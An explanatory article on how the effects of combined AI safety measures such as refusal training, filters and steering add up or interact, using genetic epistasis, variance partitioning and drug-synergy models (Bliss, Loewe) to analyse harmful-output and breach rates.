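# Additive and epistatic effects when AI safety measures are combined

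## What it means for the effects of safety measures to add up

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. They can produce harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon, and developers usually combine several safety measures to reduce it. The effects of two measures are additive if each reduces harmful output by the same amount whether or not the other is present. If the effect of one depends on whether the other is present, the two measures interact. Geneticists call the same kind of dependence between genes epistasis.

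The usual reason for using several safety measures is that if one lets something through, the next may still stop it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this strategy defence-in-depth in *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of an international expert report on AI safety. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from a second measure, but a developer who has tested the two measures only separately has to guess how large the benefit will be.

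### The measures and where they act

A measure can act at any point between the raw training data and the answer that the user reads.

- Data filtering comes first: developers remove harmful or dangerous text from the data before they train the model on it.
- Fine-tuning follows the main round of training. Developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples or ratings, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces.
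- Refusal training is fine-tuning with a narrower aim, to teach the model to decline harmful requests.
- Steering acts while the model is producing an answer, by shifting its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word.
- A runtime filter is a separate check on the user's prompt, on the model's answer or on both, and it blocks what it classifies as harmful.

Each of these covers several techniques. Data filtering includes keyword filters and trained classifiers, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The report also gives a reason not to rely on filtering alone: a model may piece together a dangerous procedure from harmless chemistry texts that no filter would remove. The version of steering in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds internal features associated with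 safety and raises their activation during the first words of the answer.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, divide the route more finely, into six stages. Besides training, input filters and output filters, they include changes to the prompt (such as adding safety instructions), intervention inside the model, and revision of the finished answer.

The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that developers increasingly deploy safety-trained models together with input filters, output filters and other monitors. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company cleaned and filtered the training data for Claude Fable 5.1, fine-tuned the model towards a written set of values, and added classifiers that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. On Anthropic's website, the model also receives safety instructions through a system prompt (standing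 instructions that precede the user's text).

### The harmful-output rate

Comparing safety measures requires a number, such as the harmful-output rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the system gives a harmful answer. A grader marks each answer to a fixed set of prompts as harmful or not. If it marks 120 out of 1,000 answers as harmful, the rate is 12%. When the prompts are written to get past the safeguards, this share is a breach rate, which many papers call the attack success rate.

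The breach rate depends on how the testers do each of these things. Early graders searched answers for keywords and often misjudged them. Most graders are now language models, and Luo and Han note that these still make errors in both directions. The number of attempts matters even more. In their tests of Vicuna, an older open model, undisguised harmful requests had a breach rate of 58% with five attempts per request and 98% with eighty, because a single success counted as a breach. Two rates are therefore comparable only if the prompts, the grader and the number of attempts were the same.

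Some developers publish the rate of harmless responses instead of the rate of harmful ones. Anthropic, for example, described its model Claude Opus 5 by its "harmless response rates", where higher is better. Both rates give the same information, but switching from one to the other reverses the sign of every effect.

A low harmful-output rate can also be misleading. A system that refuses everything scores 0%, so careful studies report how often the system refuses harmless requests as well. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), a study of models that take images along with text, reports both rates. On Qwen3-VL, a safety prompt cut the mean breach rate from 41.25% to 24.04% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 3.00% to 22.33%. Even the effect of a single measure depends on the model. Fine-tuning barely changed the breach rate on Qwen3-VL, from 41.25% to 41.87%, but cut it from 84.00%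 to 51.09% on Kimi-VL.

### The two-by-two table

Two measures, each either on or off, give four possible systems. Testing all four is the smallest factorial design, an experiment that covers every combination of the things under study. Medical researchers use this design to study two treatments in one trial. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) describes a trial in which one group of patients receives both treatments, one receives only the first, one receives only the second, and one receives neither. Each group has a rate at which some event, such as death, occurs.

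The same layout works for safety measures, with test prompts in place of patients. Y is the harmful-output rate, and the two digits after it show whether the first and second measures are on (1) or off (0). The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | No output filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | Y00 = 30% | Y01 = 18% |
| Refusal training | Y10 = 12% | Y11 = 6% |

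Refusal training alone changes the rate by Y10 − Y00, which is −18 percentage points. The filter alone changes it by Y01 − Y00, or −12 points. Suppose that both changes carry over in full when the developer uses the measures together. The rate would then be the starting rate plus the two changes, Y00 + (Y10 − Y00) + (Y01 − Y00), and this simplifies to

additive prediction = Y10 + Y01 − Y00.

In the example that is 12 + 18 − 30 = 0%. The two measures should between them remove all the harmful output. The observed rate with both is 6%, and the gap between observation and prediction is the interaction term:

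interaction term = Y11 − (Y10 + Y01 − Y00) = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00.

Here it comes to 6 − 12 − 18 + 30 = +6 percentage points. (On other scales, such as ratios of rates, the same four numbers can give a different verdict.)

The formula can also be read as a difference between two differences, which is often more useful. Epidemiologists, who use the formula for pairs of risk factors, call it the interaction contrast, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* presents it this way. Rearranged, it is (Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00), the effect of the filter with refusal training minus its effect without refusal training. In the example, the filter removes 12 points from the untrained model and only 6 from the trained one. Refusal training removes 18 points without the filter and 12 with it, so the difference is again 6 points. The interaction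 is therefore a property of the pair and can't be attributed to either measure alone.

### Reading the sign

Safety measures aim to lower the harmful-output rate, so a positive interaction term means that the combined measures protect less than expected from the separate tests. A negative term means that they protect more, and zero means that the effects add exactly.

The meaning of the sign, however, depends on the quantity being measured. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to three kinds of instruction in a prompt, subtracting their separate effects from the joint result. It measures performance, so a negative term means the instructions together do worse than their separate effects predict. Switching from the harmful-output rate to the harmless-response rate also flips the sign without changing the size.

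Using both measures can still be worthwhile when the term is positive. In the invented example, the pair reaches 6%, the lowest of the four rates, so the filter is worth having even after refusal training. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) similarly argues that when safeguards tend to fail on the same inputs, a second one still helps if it blocks anything the first admits, although the shared failures reduce the gain.

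Some positive interaction terms arise only because an additive prediction can fall below zero, while an actual rate cannot. Luo and Han tested two input filters against five kinds of attack. PromptGuard alone cut breaches by 54.0% on average, and WildGuard alone cut them by 79.9%. If these effects added up, the two filters together would remove 133.9% of breaches, which is impossible. Together they removed 86.7%. The interaction term had to be large and positive, so it is not evidence that one filter interfered with the other.

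Interactions can also arise inside the model's calculations. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) points out that parts of a model multiply quantities together, as in self-attention, the step that relates words to each other. If two such quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Raising only the first by 1 gives 9, a gain of 3, and raising only the second by 1 gives 8, a gain of 2. Adding these gains predicts 11 when both are raised, but the actual product is 3 times 4, or 12. The extra 1 is the product of the two changes, so it appears only when both occur.

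With safety measures, four patterns are worth telling apart:

- Overlap: some harmful outputs are ones that either measure would have stopped alone, so adding the two effects counts them twice.
- Substitution: one measure leaves the other little to do, and the second therefore adds little.
- Complementary coverage: the measures close different routes to the same harm, and if attackers can switch routes, closing both may achieve more than the separate effects suggest.
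- Sign reversal: a measure that helps alone does harm when another is present, or the reverse.

The table shows how large an interaction has to be before the last of these occurs. In the example, the filter alone lowers the rate by 12 points. With an interaction term of +6, it still lowers the refusal-trained model's rate by 6 points, and with +12 it would have no effect. Above +12, switching the filter on would raise the rate.

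### Why someone has to predict

Two measures, each on or off, give four possible systems, and a developer can test them all. The number doubles with each further measure, so ten measures give 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024 combinations. Testing the bare model, each measure alone and every pair covers 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of these. The other 968 combine three or more measures.

A developer can test a runtime filter with little compute by switching it on and off in front of the same model. Other tests take far more compute. To measure the effect of data filtering, a developer has to train a second model on the unfiltered data, and to measure how filtering interacts with refusal training, they have to fine-tune both models.

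People who build models face the same problem with improvements to performance. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, notes that researchers usually measure published improvements against different baselines, so builders cannot tell whether the improvements will still help when combined. Sengupta tested five changes to a small language model by training a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each of them twice, and compared the models by their loss, a measure of error in predicting text. The larger gains mostly added up, but the largest measured interaction between two changes was still substantial. Assuming more complicated interactions are negligible, switching one change on altered the other's benefit by about 0.024 units of loss, while the stronger of the two had an average benefit of about 0.051.

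In that study, an attention gate, a small addition to the model offset by narrowing other layers, lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it to the plain baseline. Its average benefit across the selected combinations was indistinguishable from zero, so testing it alone would have been misleading. The models were tiny by current standards and loss is not a safety measurement, so the sizes of these effects do not transfer to refusal training or filters. However, choosing safety measures from separate tests poses the same difficulty.

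The Frontier Model Forum says that developers evaluate safeguards both singly and in combination, and that combined tests can reveal weaknesses in components that work correctly in isolation. But a test of the finished system fills only one cell of the table, the one where every measure is switched on. It shows how much harmful output remains, but not how much each measure contributes or what would happen if the developer dropped one.

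Anthropic fills in some of the other cells for its own model. It keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and gives outside evaluators a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. It also found that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Both systems in that comparison had already had safety training, so the result gives the effect of the instructions in a trained model and cannot by itself show whether the instructions and the training interact.

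Research papers often leave out the result for the combined measures. For Qwen3-VL, *Reading, Not Manipulating* reports a breach rate of 41.25% for the unprotected model, 24.04% with the safety prompt, and 40.38% with a steering method that acts on the model's choice among its specialised sub-networks. If the effects add up, the prompt and steering together should give a rate of 23.17%, but only a run with both could confirm this.

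Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the measured performance of a stack of seven safeguards with an estimate calculated from separate measurements of the safeguards. The full stack let through more attacks than estimated in every comparison precise enough to be conclusive. Its rate of false refusals was also higher than estimated, at 0.83 rather than 0.60.

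## How genetics separates additive effects from epistasis

Geneticists had to predict combinations from separate tests long before AI developers did. A gene occupies a fixed position on a chromosome, called its locus, and can come in different versions, called alleles. *The Language of Gene Interaction* (Phillips, 1998) recounts that soon after biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, they learned that they could not always predict the combined effect of genes from what each did alone. The word epistasis dates from that period. It gained a second meaning within about ten years, and both meanings are still in use.

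### From masking to departure from a sum

The English geneticist William Bateson coined the word "epistasis", which translates as "standing upon". Phillips traces its first use to 1908 and its clearest explanation to *Mendel's Principles of Heredity* (Bateson, 1909). Bateson used it there for masking, where an allele at one locus prevents an allele at another from showing its effect. In *Epistasis*, a review of the term's definitions, Cordell (2002) illustrates masking with hair colour in mice.

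| | No G allele | At least one G allele |
|---|---|---|
| No B allele | White | Grey |
| At least one B allele | Black | Grey |

A mouse with a G allele has grey hair whatever alleles it has at the B locus, so G hides the difference between white and black. In Bateson's terms, the G locus is epistatic to the B locus. The reverse is not true, because G's effect is visible whether the mouse would otherwise be white or black.

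*The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (Fisher, 1918) defined epistasis more broadly. Mendel's followers studied sharp differences, such as white against black hair, while a rival school measured traits that vary continuously, such as height. Fisher showed that many genes with small effects could produce continuous variation. The simplest version of this theory adds up the genes' effects, and Fisher used the word "epistacy" for any "deviation from the addition of superimposed effects" between genes. Fisher gave sex as one example of effects that do not add. If a gene affects height more in men than in women, its effect depends on sex.

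This deviation is the same quantity as the interaction term for two safety measures. Masking usually produces a deviation. Suppose white hair scores 0 for pigment, grey 50 and black 100. Adding the effects of G and B predicts 150 for a mouse with both, but the actual score is 50. Effects can also fail to add without any masking. In the invented example, the output filter removed 6 points after refusal training instead of 12. That is epistasis as Fisher defined it, but it isn't masking, because the filter still had an effect.

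Masking is also difficult to apply to outcomes with only two values, such as being ill or well. Cordell considers a disease that requires a certain allele at each of two loci. Each locus masks the other, because neither has a visible effect without the required allele at the other. Geneticists usually treat this as epistasis. They usually see no epistasis when either of two genotypes is enough to cause disease, yet masking occurs there too, because neither genotype makes a visible difference in someone who already has the other. The two cases are the same table with ill and well swapped, because when illness requires both alleles, lacking either one is enough for health.

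### Average effects and the division of variance

Fisher's paper also introduced the term variance (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018, *A century of variance*). The variance of a trait is the average squared distance of individuals from the mean. If independent causes have additive effects on a trait, the variances they produce also add up. For example, if one cause alone produces a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3 and another produces 4, together they produce 5, because 9 plus 16 is 25. A geneticist can therefore say what share of the variance comes from each cause.

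Geneticists use the average effect of an allele to divide the variance when effects do not add. The average effect is the change in the trait from swapping one allele for another, averaged over the genetic backgrounds in the population. The filter in the invented example also has an average effect in an imagined population of systems. It removes 11.4 points on average if a tenth of the systems have refusal training, but the same filter removes 6.6 points if nine tenths have it.

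The division then works in steps. The geneticist finds the sum of single-allele effects that comes closest to the observed values, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. The variance of the values predicted by this sum is the additive variance. What the sum fails to predict is left over, and the variance of this remainder has two parts:

- Dominance variance comes from within a locus. Humans and many other organisms carry two copies of most genes, and the second copy of an allele may change the trait by more or less than the first.
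- Interaction variance, also called epistatic variance, comes from combinations of alleles at different loci.

Suppose a single locus has two alleles, A and a, with frequencies p and q, and the genotypes aa, Aa and AA have trait values −a, d and +a. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, give the average effect of replacing a with A as a + d(q − p). If mating is random, the additive variance is 2pq times the square of this effect, and the dominance variance is (2pqd)². Both variances depend on the allele frequencies, so the split between them describes the gene in a particular population.

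Two loci with three possible allele pairs each give nine genotypes. Fisher saw no biological reason why the measurement for each genotype should be the exact sum of one value for each locus. Describing the departures from these sums takes four more quantities for every pair of loci, which was more than the data of the time could determine. Fisher therefore considered only interactions between pairs of loci. He also thought more complex interactions were unlikely to have a different statistical effect.

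Applying the same procedure to safety measures shows that effects can be almost entirely additive by share of variance while separate tests still predict the combination poorly. Suppose that the four systems in the invented example, with harmful-output rates of 30%, 18%, 12% and 6%, are equally common. The total variance is 78.75 squared percentage points, of which 76.5, or 97%, are additive and 2.25 come from the interaction. Yet the prediction from separate tests was 6 points too low. The additive share is high because the best-fitting sum misses each system's rate by only 1.5 points. But fitting that sum requires the rates of all four systems, and a developer who has not yet tested the combination does not have the rate for the system with both measures.

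### A worked example with two redundant loci

The additive share's dependence on allele frequencies is easiest to see in haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene and so have no dominance. Suppose two loci can each carry a protective allele, and either allele is enough to prevent a trait, so the trait appears only when both are absent. Each allele is absent with probability q, independently of the other.

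1. The trait appears in a share q² of the population. Scoring it as 1 when present and 0 when absent gives a total variance of q²(1 − q²).
2. An organism with the protective allele at the first locus never has the trait. Without that allele it has the trait with chance q, the chance that the other allele is absent too. The average effect of the first protective allele is therefore −q.
3. Whether the allele is present varies across the population with variance q(1 − q). Multiplying by the square of the average effect gives q³(1 − q) for the first locus. The second contributes the same amount, so the additive variance is 2(1 − q)q³.
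4. Subtracting this from the total leaves an interaction variance of q²(1 − q)².

The additive share of the variance is 2q/(1 + q).

| Chance that each protective allele is absent | Share of population with the trait | Total variance | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.1539 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 67% |
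| 0.1 | 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 18% |

The same mechanism explains every row. When protective alleles are rare, an organism with one nearly always lacks the other, so each allele has its full effect and the effects look additive. When they are common, most organisms with one also have the other, so adding or removing one usually changes nothing. The trait then depends on the rare combination in which both are missing.

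The equivalent for AI would be two measures that each stop all harmful output alone. The rate of harmful output is 100% with neither measure and 0% with either or both, so the additive prediction for both together is −100% and the interaction term is +100 percentage points. The interaction term stays the same however many systems use each measure. The additive share of the variance changes with those numbers and can take almost any value.

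The share falls quickly as redundancy increases. With L redundant loci it is Lq^(L−1)(1 − q)/(1 − q^L), which is about 1% for ten loci and q = 0.5.

### One fixed background or an average over many

Geneticists call the two measures of interaction in this example statistical epistasis and physiological epistasis. Statistical epistasis, which comes from Fisher, is a departure from average effects in a population. Physiological epistasis, a term Cheverud and Routman introduced in 1995, is calculated from the values of the genotypes without weighting them by how common they are. With two loci, and everything else about the organism held constant, this calculation amounts to measuring the interaction against one fixed background.

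The interaction term for two safety measures is of this second kind, because the developer switches the two measures on and off while keeping the model, the prompts, the grader and all the other measures the same. A different base model, or a third measure already in place, is a new background and may give a different interaction term.

Phillips points out that an interaction calculated from particular genotypes holds only for the genotypes and loci studied. It is also still a statistical description, and does not help identify the physical mechanism. Fisher's averages depend less on which genotypes are sampled, and they are the quantities needed to describe evolution, but they can hide how the genes interact.

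Sengupta's attention gate improved the plain baseline but had no clear benefit on average. These results do not contradict each other, because the first is an effect against one fixed background and the second is an average across backgrounds. The first is more relevant to a developer whose model resembles the plain baseline. A developer who has already made several of the other changes would do better to test the gate on that model, since even the average might mislead.

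### What shares of variance can show

*Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) reports that additive variance makes up more than half of the genetic variance in most populations, and often nearly all of it, even though molecular biology suggests that genes interact constantly. Part of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share half the additive variance and a smaller part of the non-additive variance. If genetic effects are additive and shared surroundings do not matter, the correlation between identical twins should be exactly twice that between fraternal twins. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. Shared surroundings could hide an effect of interactions, but Hill and colleagues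 think it unlikely that the two would cancel so exactly.

Their explanation is that most alleles are either rare or very common. When an allele is rare, nearly everyone who differs at that locus differs by one copy against a similar background, so a straight line fits the differences well. The total variance also tends to be small at the frequencies where interactions account for a large share of it. The redundant loci follow this pattern. Their total variance is more than fifteen times as large at q = 0.9 as at q = 0.1, so a pool of many such pairs would look mostly additive.

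Hill and colleagues calculated the effect for several kinds of interaction. In one model, there is no additive variance when the two alleles at each locus are equally common. With the frequencies expected from mutation and chance in a population of 1,000, the additive share rises to 92%. For a version of the redundancy example with two copies of each gene, it rises from 27% to 75%. The 27% is below the 67% for haploid organisms because a locus is unprotected only when both copies lack the protective allele, and because some of the variance is now dominance variance. However, with 100 redundant loci, the additive share is close to zero at all the frequencies they considered.

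Some measurements show lower additive shares. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* reports on yeast bred from several parent strains and grown in ten conditions. After 72 hours, genetic differences explained 95% to 99% of the variance, but additive effects explained only 38% to 76%. This does not necessarily conflict with the findings in natural populations, because breeding experiments can make otherwise rare alleles common. A direct test of this allele frequency explanation in maize, which compared ordinary populations with crosses of inbred lines, was inconclusive. The review *Open problems in human trait genetics* still lists whether the additive model is true as an open question.

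Huang and Mackay accept that additive variance is usually large, but they object to inferring from this that interactions between genes are unimportant. The standard method fits additive effects first and assigns interactions only the remaining variance, so it counts variance caused by interactions as additive if a sum can fit it. When Huang and Mackay instead gave priority to dominance, or to interactions between pairs of loci, those terms usually captured most of the variance, even in simulated traits that were purely additive.

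They then analysed the heights of 5,497 unrelated people. By their estimates, a model that fitted dominance first and another that fitted interactions first each explained a substantial share of the variation, more than the additive model did, even though they had simply assumed that the rarer alleles were recessive and had paired the interacting loci at random. They do not recommend either model, but use them to show that the same reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion, that additive effects are unimportant.

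The redundant loci are a small example of this argument. At q = 0.9, a sum of the loci's separate effects explains 95% of the variance in a trait that depends entirely on their combination. A variable that records only whether both alleles are missing also explains 95% of the variance in a purely additive trait, which rises by one unit for each missing allele. Both shares are the squared correlation between the number of missing alleles and whether both are missing, so neither share is enough to identify which mechanism produced the data.

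The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hill and colleagues say that their calculations allow for strong interactions between genes, and Huang and Mackay regard additive variance as essential for predicting how relatives resemble each other and how a population responds to breeding. Which effects matter depends on the purpose of the prediction. A breeder choosing parents needs the average effects, while a doctor predicting whether a particular patient will fall ill needs the combined effect of that patient's alleles. A developer about to release a particular system likewise needs the combined effect of its safety measures.

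Cordell notes that at least five very different causal mechanisms can produce data in which the effects of two risk factors multiply, and that effects which add on one scale may interact on another. A positive interaction term between a filter and refusal training could likewise have several explanations. To tell them apart, a developer would have to look at which prompts each measure stops.

### When an interaction changes the direction of an effect

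Geneticists also classify interactions by whether a mutation's effect changes only in size or also in direction. In magnitude epistasis, a mutation has a larger or smaller effect on a different genetic background, but in the same direction. In sign epistasis, a mutation that is beneficial on one background is harmful on another. If this is true of both mutations in a pair, it is reciprocal sign epistasis. *Have you tried turning it off and on again*, a paper on laboratory evolution, gives the hypothetical example of a cell that produces more ethanol, which can help it against competitors only if it can tolerate ethanol itself.

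Refusal training and the filter can illustrate all three. The table keeps the rates at 30% with neither measure, 12% with refusal training alone and 18% with the filter alone, and varies only the interaction term.

| Interaction term | Rate with both | Effect of adding the filter to refusal training | Effect of adding refusal training to the filter | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 points | 6% | −6 points | −12 points | Magnitude |
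| +15 points | 15% | +3 points | −3 points | Sign |
| +20 points | 20% | +8 points | +2 points | Reciprocal sign |

The distinction matters for anyone who improves a system one step at a time. In the last row, a developer who starts with the filter reaches 18%. Adding refusal training raises the rate to 20%, and removing the filter raises it to 30%. Either change makes the system worse, even though refusal training alone would give 12%. Evolution can get stuck in the same way, because natural selection tends to remove each harmful intermediate step. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports the general result that there can be more than one such stopping point only if some pair of mutations shows reciprocal sign epistasis. Such a pair does not guarantee more than one stopping point, because changes at other loci may offer a way round.

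How often effects change sign is less clear. *Epistasis and cryptic QTL identified using modified bulk segregant analysis*, a study of copper resistance in yeast, found no sign epistasis and presented this as evidence that it is relatively rare, at least for that trait and those strains. Other work has found sign epistasis in particular genes.

Nghe, Kogenaru and Tans (2018), in *Sign epistasis caused by hierarchy within signalling cascades*, studied one reason a mutation's effect can change sign, using the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In a signalling cascade, one gene's product regulates the next gene. A mutation's effect could change sign whenever the best setting for one gene depended on the setting of another, regardless of the genetic details. This happened more readily in genes further down the cascade.

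### How far the analogy holds

A safety measure that is either on or off resembles a haploid locus with two alleles. The arithmetic of the two-by-two table and the classes of magnitude and sign epistasis apply unchanged, because they require only four rates measured under the same conditions. The redundancy example also applies, provided that each measure is sufficient alone. Dominance does not apply, because it concerns two inherited copies of the same gene and an AI system does not inherit two copies of a safety measure.

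Many measures can vary in strength, however. A runtime filter has a threshold, and a developer can steer a model's activations strongly or weakly. Two measures with three settings each give nine systems to test and four independent interaction quantities, the same numbers that Fisher found for two loci with three genotypes each. The middle setting may have more or less than half the effect of the strong one, but this is a property of a single measure and does not involve paired copies of a gene. A claim that two measures interact should therefore specify their settings.

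The result from Nghe and colleagues suggests where sign reversals might occur when the strength of safety measures is adjustable. For many filters, a stricter threshold can only lower the harmful-output rate, so by that metric there is no best intermediate threshold for another safety measure to shift. When the developer also counts refusals of harmless requests, an intermediate threshold is usually best. If refusal training shifts that threshold, making the filter stricter could improve the untrained system and worsen the trained one. Language models may not behave like bacterial cascades, but a developer can check for this reversal by repeating the threshold test after training.

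The order of safety measures can also matter. Fine-tuning a model for one purpose and then for another may give different weights from doing so in the reverse order, whereas two organisms with the same genotype are genetically identical whichever mutation their ancestors acquired first. With both steps applied, there could therefore be two different systems, and the smallest complete experiment would have five systems instead of four. The genetic table applies to training steps only for a stated order, but it applies without change to measures that a developer can switch on or off at any time, such as an output filter in front of a finished model.

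The largest difference from genetics is that people choose which safety measures a system has. Additive variance is useful in breeding and evolution mainly because offspring inherit alleles from their parents. Safety measures are not reshuffled in this way from one generation of systems to the next, so a high additive share would not support comparable predictions. There is also no natural population of systems that determines how common each measure is. A harmful-output rate is an average over varied test prompts, but this gives no frequencies for the measures.

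Additive and epistatic effects are harder to separate in the systems companies have released, because developers who use one safety measure often use several, whereas the worked example assumed that the two protective alleles occur independently. The same problem arises in genetics when alleles tend to occur together, and Hill and colleagues note that this can make variance from real interactions look additive or dominant. If every released system had either both measures or neither, no analysis of their harmful-output rates could separate additive from epistatic effects.

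In an experiment, the researcher sets the frequencies. Testing every combination equally often puts each measure in half the systems, like setting q to 0.5. This is sensible for an experiment, but the resulting average effect may be of little use to a company whose systems all have refusal training. Readers can work out the average effect for the mix of systems they care about if a study reports all four rates, but not if it reports only the average effects.

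## How the choice of scale creates or removes an interaction

Even with all four rates, a developer cannot tell whether two safety measures interact until they choose a scale. The interaction term compares differences in percentage points, but an analyst could just as well compare ratios. The same pair of measures can fall short of the additive prediction on one scale and exceed it on another.

### Three predictions from the same tests

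Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of test prompts, and each of two measures alone lowers the rate to 20%. Three common scales give different predictions for both measures combined.

- In percentage points, each measure removes 20 points, so both should remove 40. The prediction is Y10 + Y01 − Y00, or 0%.
- On the log-rate scale, each measure halves the rate, so both should halve it twice. The prediction is Y10 × Y01 / Y00, or 10%. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so effects that multiply the rate add on this scale.
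- On the log-odds scale, the analyst first converts each rate p into odds, p/(1 − p), the number of harmful answers for every harmless one. The odds are 0.667 with neither measure and 0.25 with either, so each measure multiplies them by 0.375. Both should give 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.094, which is a rate of 8.6%.

| Scale | Prediction if each alone gives 20% | An observed 9% is | Prediction if each alone gives 10% |
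|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0% | Worse than predicted | −20% |
| Log rate | 10% | Better than predicted | 2.5% |
| Log-odds | 8.6% | Slightly worse than predicted | 1.8% |

In the last column, the measures are stronger, and each removes 30 points from a starting rate of 40%. The additive prediction is therefore −20%, which is impossible. The additive prediction for Luo and Han's two input filters was also impossible. The other two predictions in the column stay above zero.

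The interaction in the earlier example of refusal training and an output filter also changes sign. The rates were 30%, 18%, 12% and 6%, and the interaction term was +6 points. The predicted rate is 7.2% on the log-rate scale and 6.5% on the log-odds scale, so the observed 6% is slightly better than expected on both.

This also happens with real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the risk of lung cancer as 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding the two separate increases in risk to the baseline predicts 1.51%, far below the actual risk, while multiplying the baseline by the two relative risks predicts 5.79%, which is too high.

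If both measures have an effect, the additive and multiplicative predictions cannot both be right. To see why, multiply the two separate effects together:

(Y10 − Y00)(Y01 − Y00) = Y10Y01 − Y00(Y10 + Y01) + Y00².

If the multiplicative prediction holds, Y10Y01 equals Y11Y00. If the additive prediction holds, Y10 + Y01 equals Y11 + Y00. If both hold, (Y10 − Y00)(Y01 − Y00) equals zero, so at least one measure has no effect. Two measures that both have an effect must therefore interact on at least one of these scales, which is why VanderWeele and Knol consider it relatively uninteresting to learn that two factors interact on some scale.

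On the log-rate scale, the result also depends on whether the developer counts harmful or harmless answers. If the observed harmful-response rate with both measures is 9%, the harmless-response rates in the first example are 60% with neither measure, 80% with either one and 91% with both. Each measure alone multiplies the harmless-response rate by 4/3, so the predicted rate for both is 106.7%, which is impossible. The pair now looks worse than predicted, although it looked better than predicted when the developer counted harmful answers. Log-odds avoid this problem because counting harmless answers instead only inverts the odds.

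### Bliss independence and Loewe additivity

Bliss independence, which Chester Bliss proposed in 1939, is one of the standard definitions of "no interaction" between two drugs in pharmacology, and it is the same as the log-rate prediction. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* explains that the second drug can still block what the first one misses. If one drug blocks 50% of its targets and the other 60%, the share that escapes both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

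Bliss independence assumes that a second safety measure stops the same share of the harmful outputs that get past the first as it would stop alone. It stops a smaller share if the two tend to miss the same prompts. In Luo and Han's tests, PromptGuard alone left 46.0% of breaches and WildGuard alone left 20.1%, so Bliss independence predicts that the pair would leave 9.2%, but the pair left 13.3%. These figures are averages over five kinds of attack, and a more careful comparison would multiply the shares for each attack separately. The Bliss prediction is still more useful here than the additive one, which is impossible.

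The other standard answer is Loewe additivity, which Siegfried Walter Loewe developed in the 1920s. Two drugs are additive in this sense if they act as doses of a single drug. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, give the condition as

a/A + b/B = 1,

where a and b are the doses in the combination, and A and B are the doses at which each drug alone would have the same effect as the combination.

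Loewe additivity suits two rounds of refusal training on similar examples better than it suits two different filters. Suppose one round of 1,000 examples lowers the harmful-output rate from 40% to 20%, and a single round of 2,000 lowers it to 15%. Loewe additivity predicts 15% for two rounds of 1,000, while Bliss independence predicts 10%. If the developer observes 15%, the rounds appear to interfere with each other under Bliss independence, even though the second round had the same effect as adding more of the same data to the first.

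The condition also covers examples of unequal strength. Suppose a second type of example is twice as effective, so that 1,000 of them alone would give 15%. A mixture of 1,000 ordinary and 500 stronger examples should then also give 15%, because 1,000/2,000 + 500/1,000 = 1.

The sham experiment combines a drug with itself. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* lists Loewe additivity as passing this test and Bliss independence as failing it, and some pharmacologists have therefore preferred Loewe additivity in all cases. Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024) disagree in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*. They checked the original papers and found that Bliss wrote about drugs with different toxic actions, and Loewe about drugs with the same site of action. They also cite simulations of drugs binding to their targets, in which a version of Bliss independence predicted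 the result when the drugs had different targets, and Loewe additivity predicted it when they shared a target.

Simulations of this kind show that each prediction follows from its assumptions, but not how often real drugs meet those assumptions. Tang and colleagues more cautiously note that little is known about whether the models' mechanistic justifications hold in reality, and they recommend using both models to find combinations worth investigating. They also warn that researchers tend to favour whichever model predicts the weaker combined effect, because this makes it easier to report synergy.

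Bliss independence is the more natural starting point for two filters that work in different ways, such as a keyword list and a trained classifier. Loewe additivity is more natural for two rounds of similar fine-tuning, but it takes more testing because the developer has to know how the rate changes with the amount of training. The developer should name whichever one they choose. A 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed on this rule for drugs, so pharmacologists who follow it write "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy" instead of just "synergy".

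### Floors and ceilings

Since a rate cannot fall below 0%, the interaction term in percentage points cannot be lower than Y00 − Y10 − Y01. If each of two measures alone lowers the rate from 40% to 1%, the interaction term is at least +38 points, even if the pair stops every harmful output. This could mean that the measures are substitutes, but two measures with unrelated mechanisms would give the same result, because either one leaves only 1 point for the other to remove.

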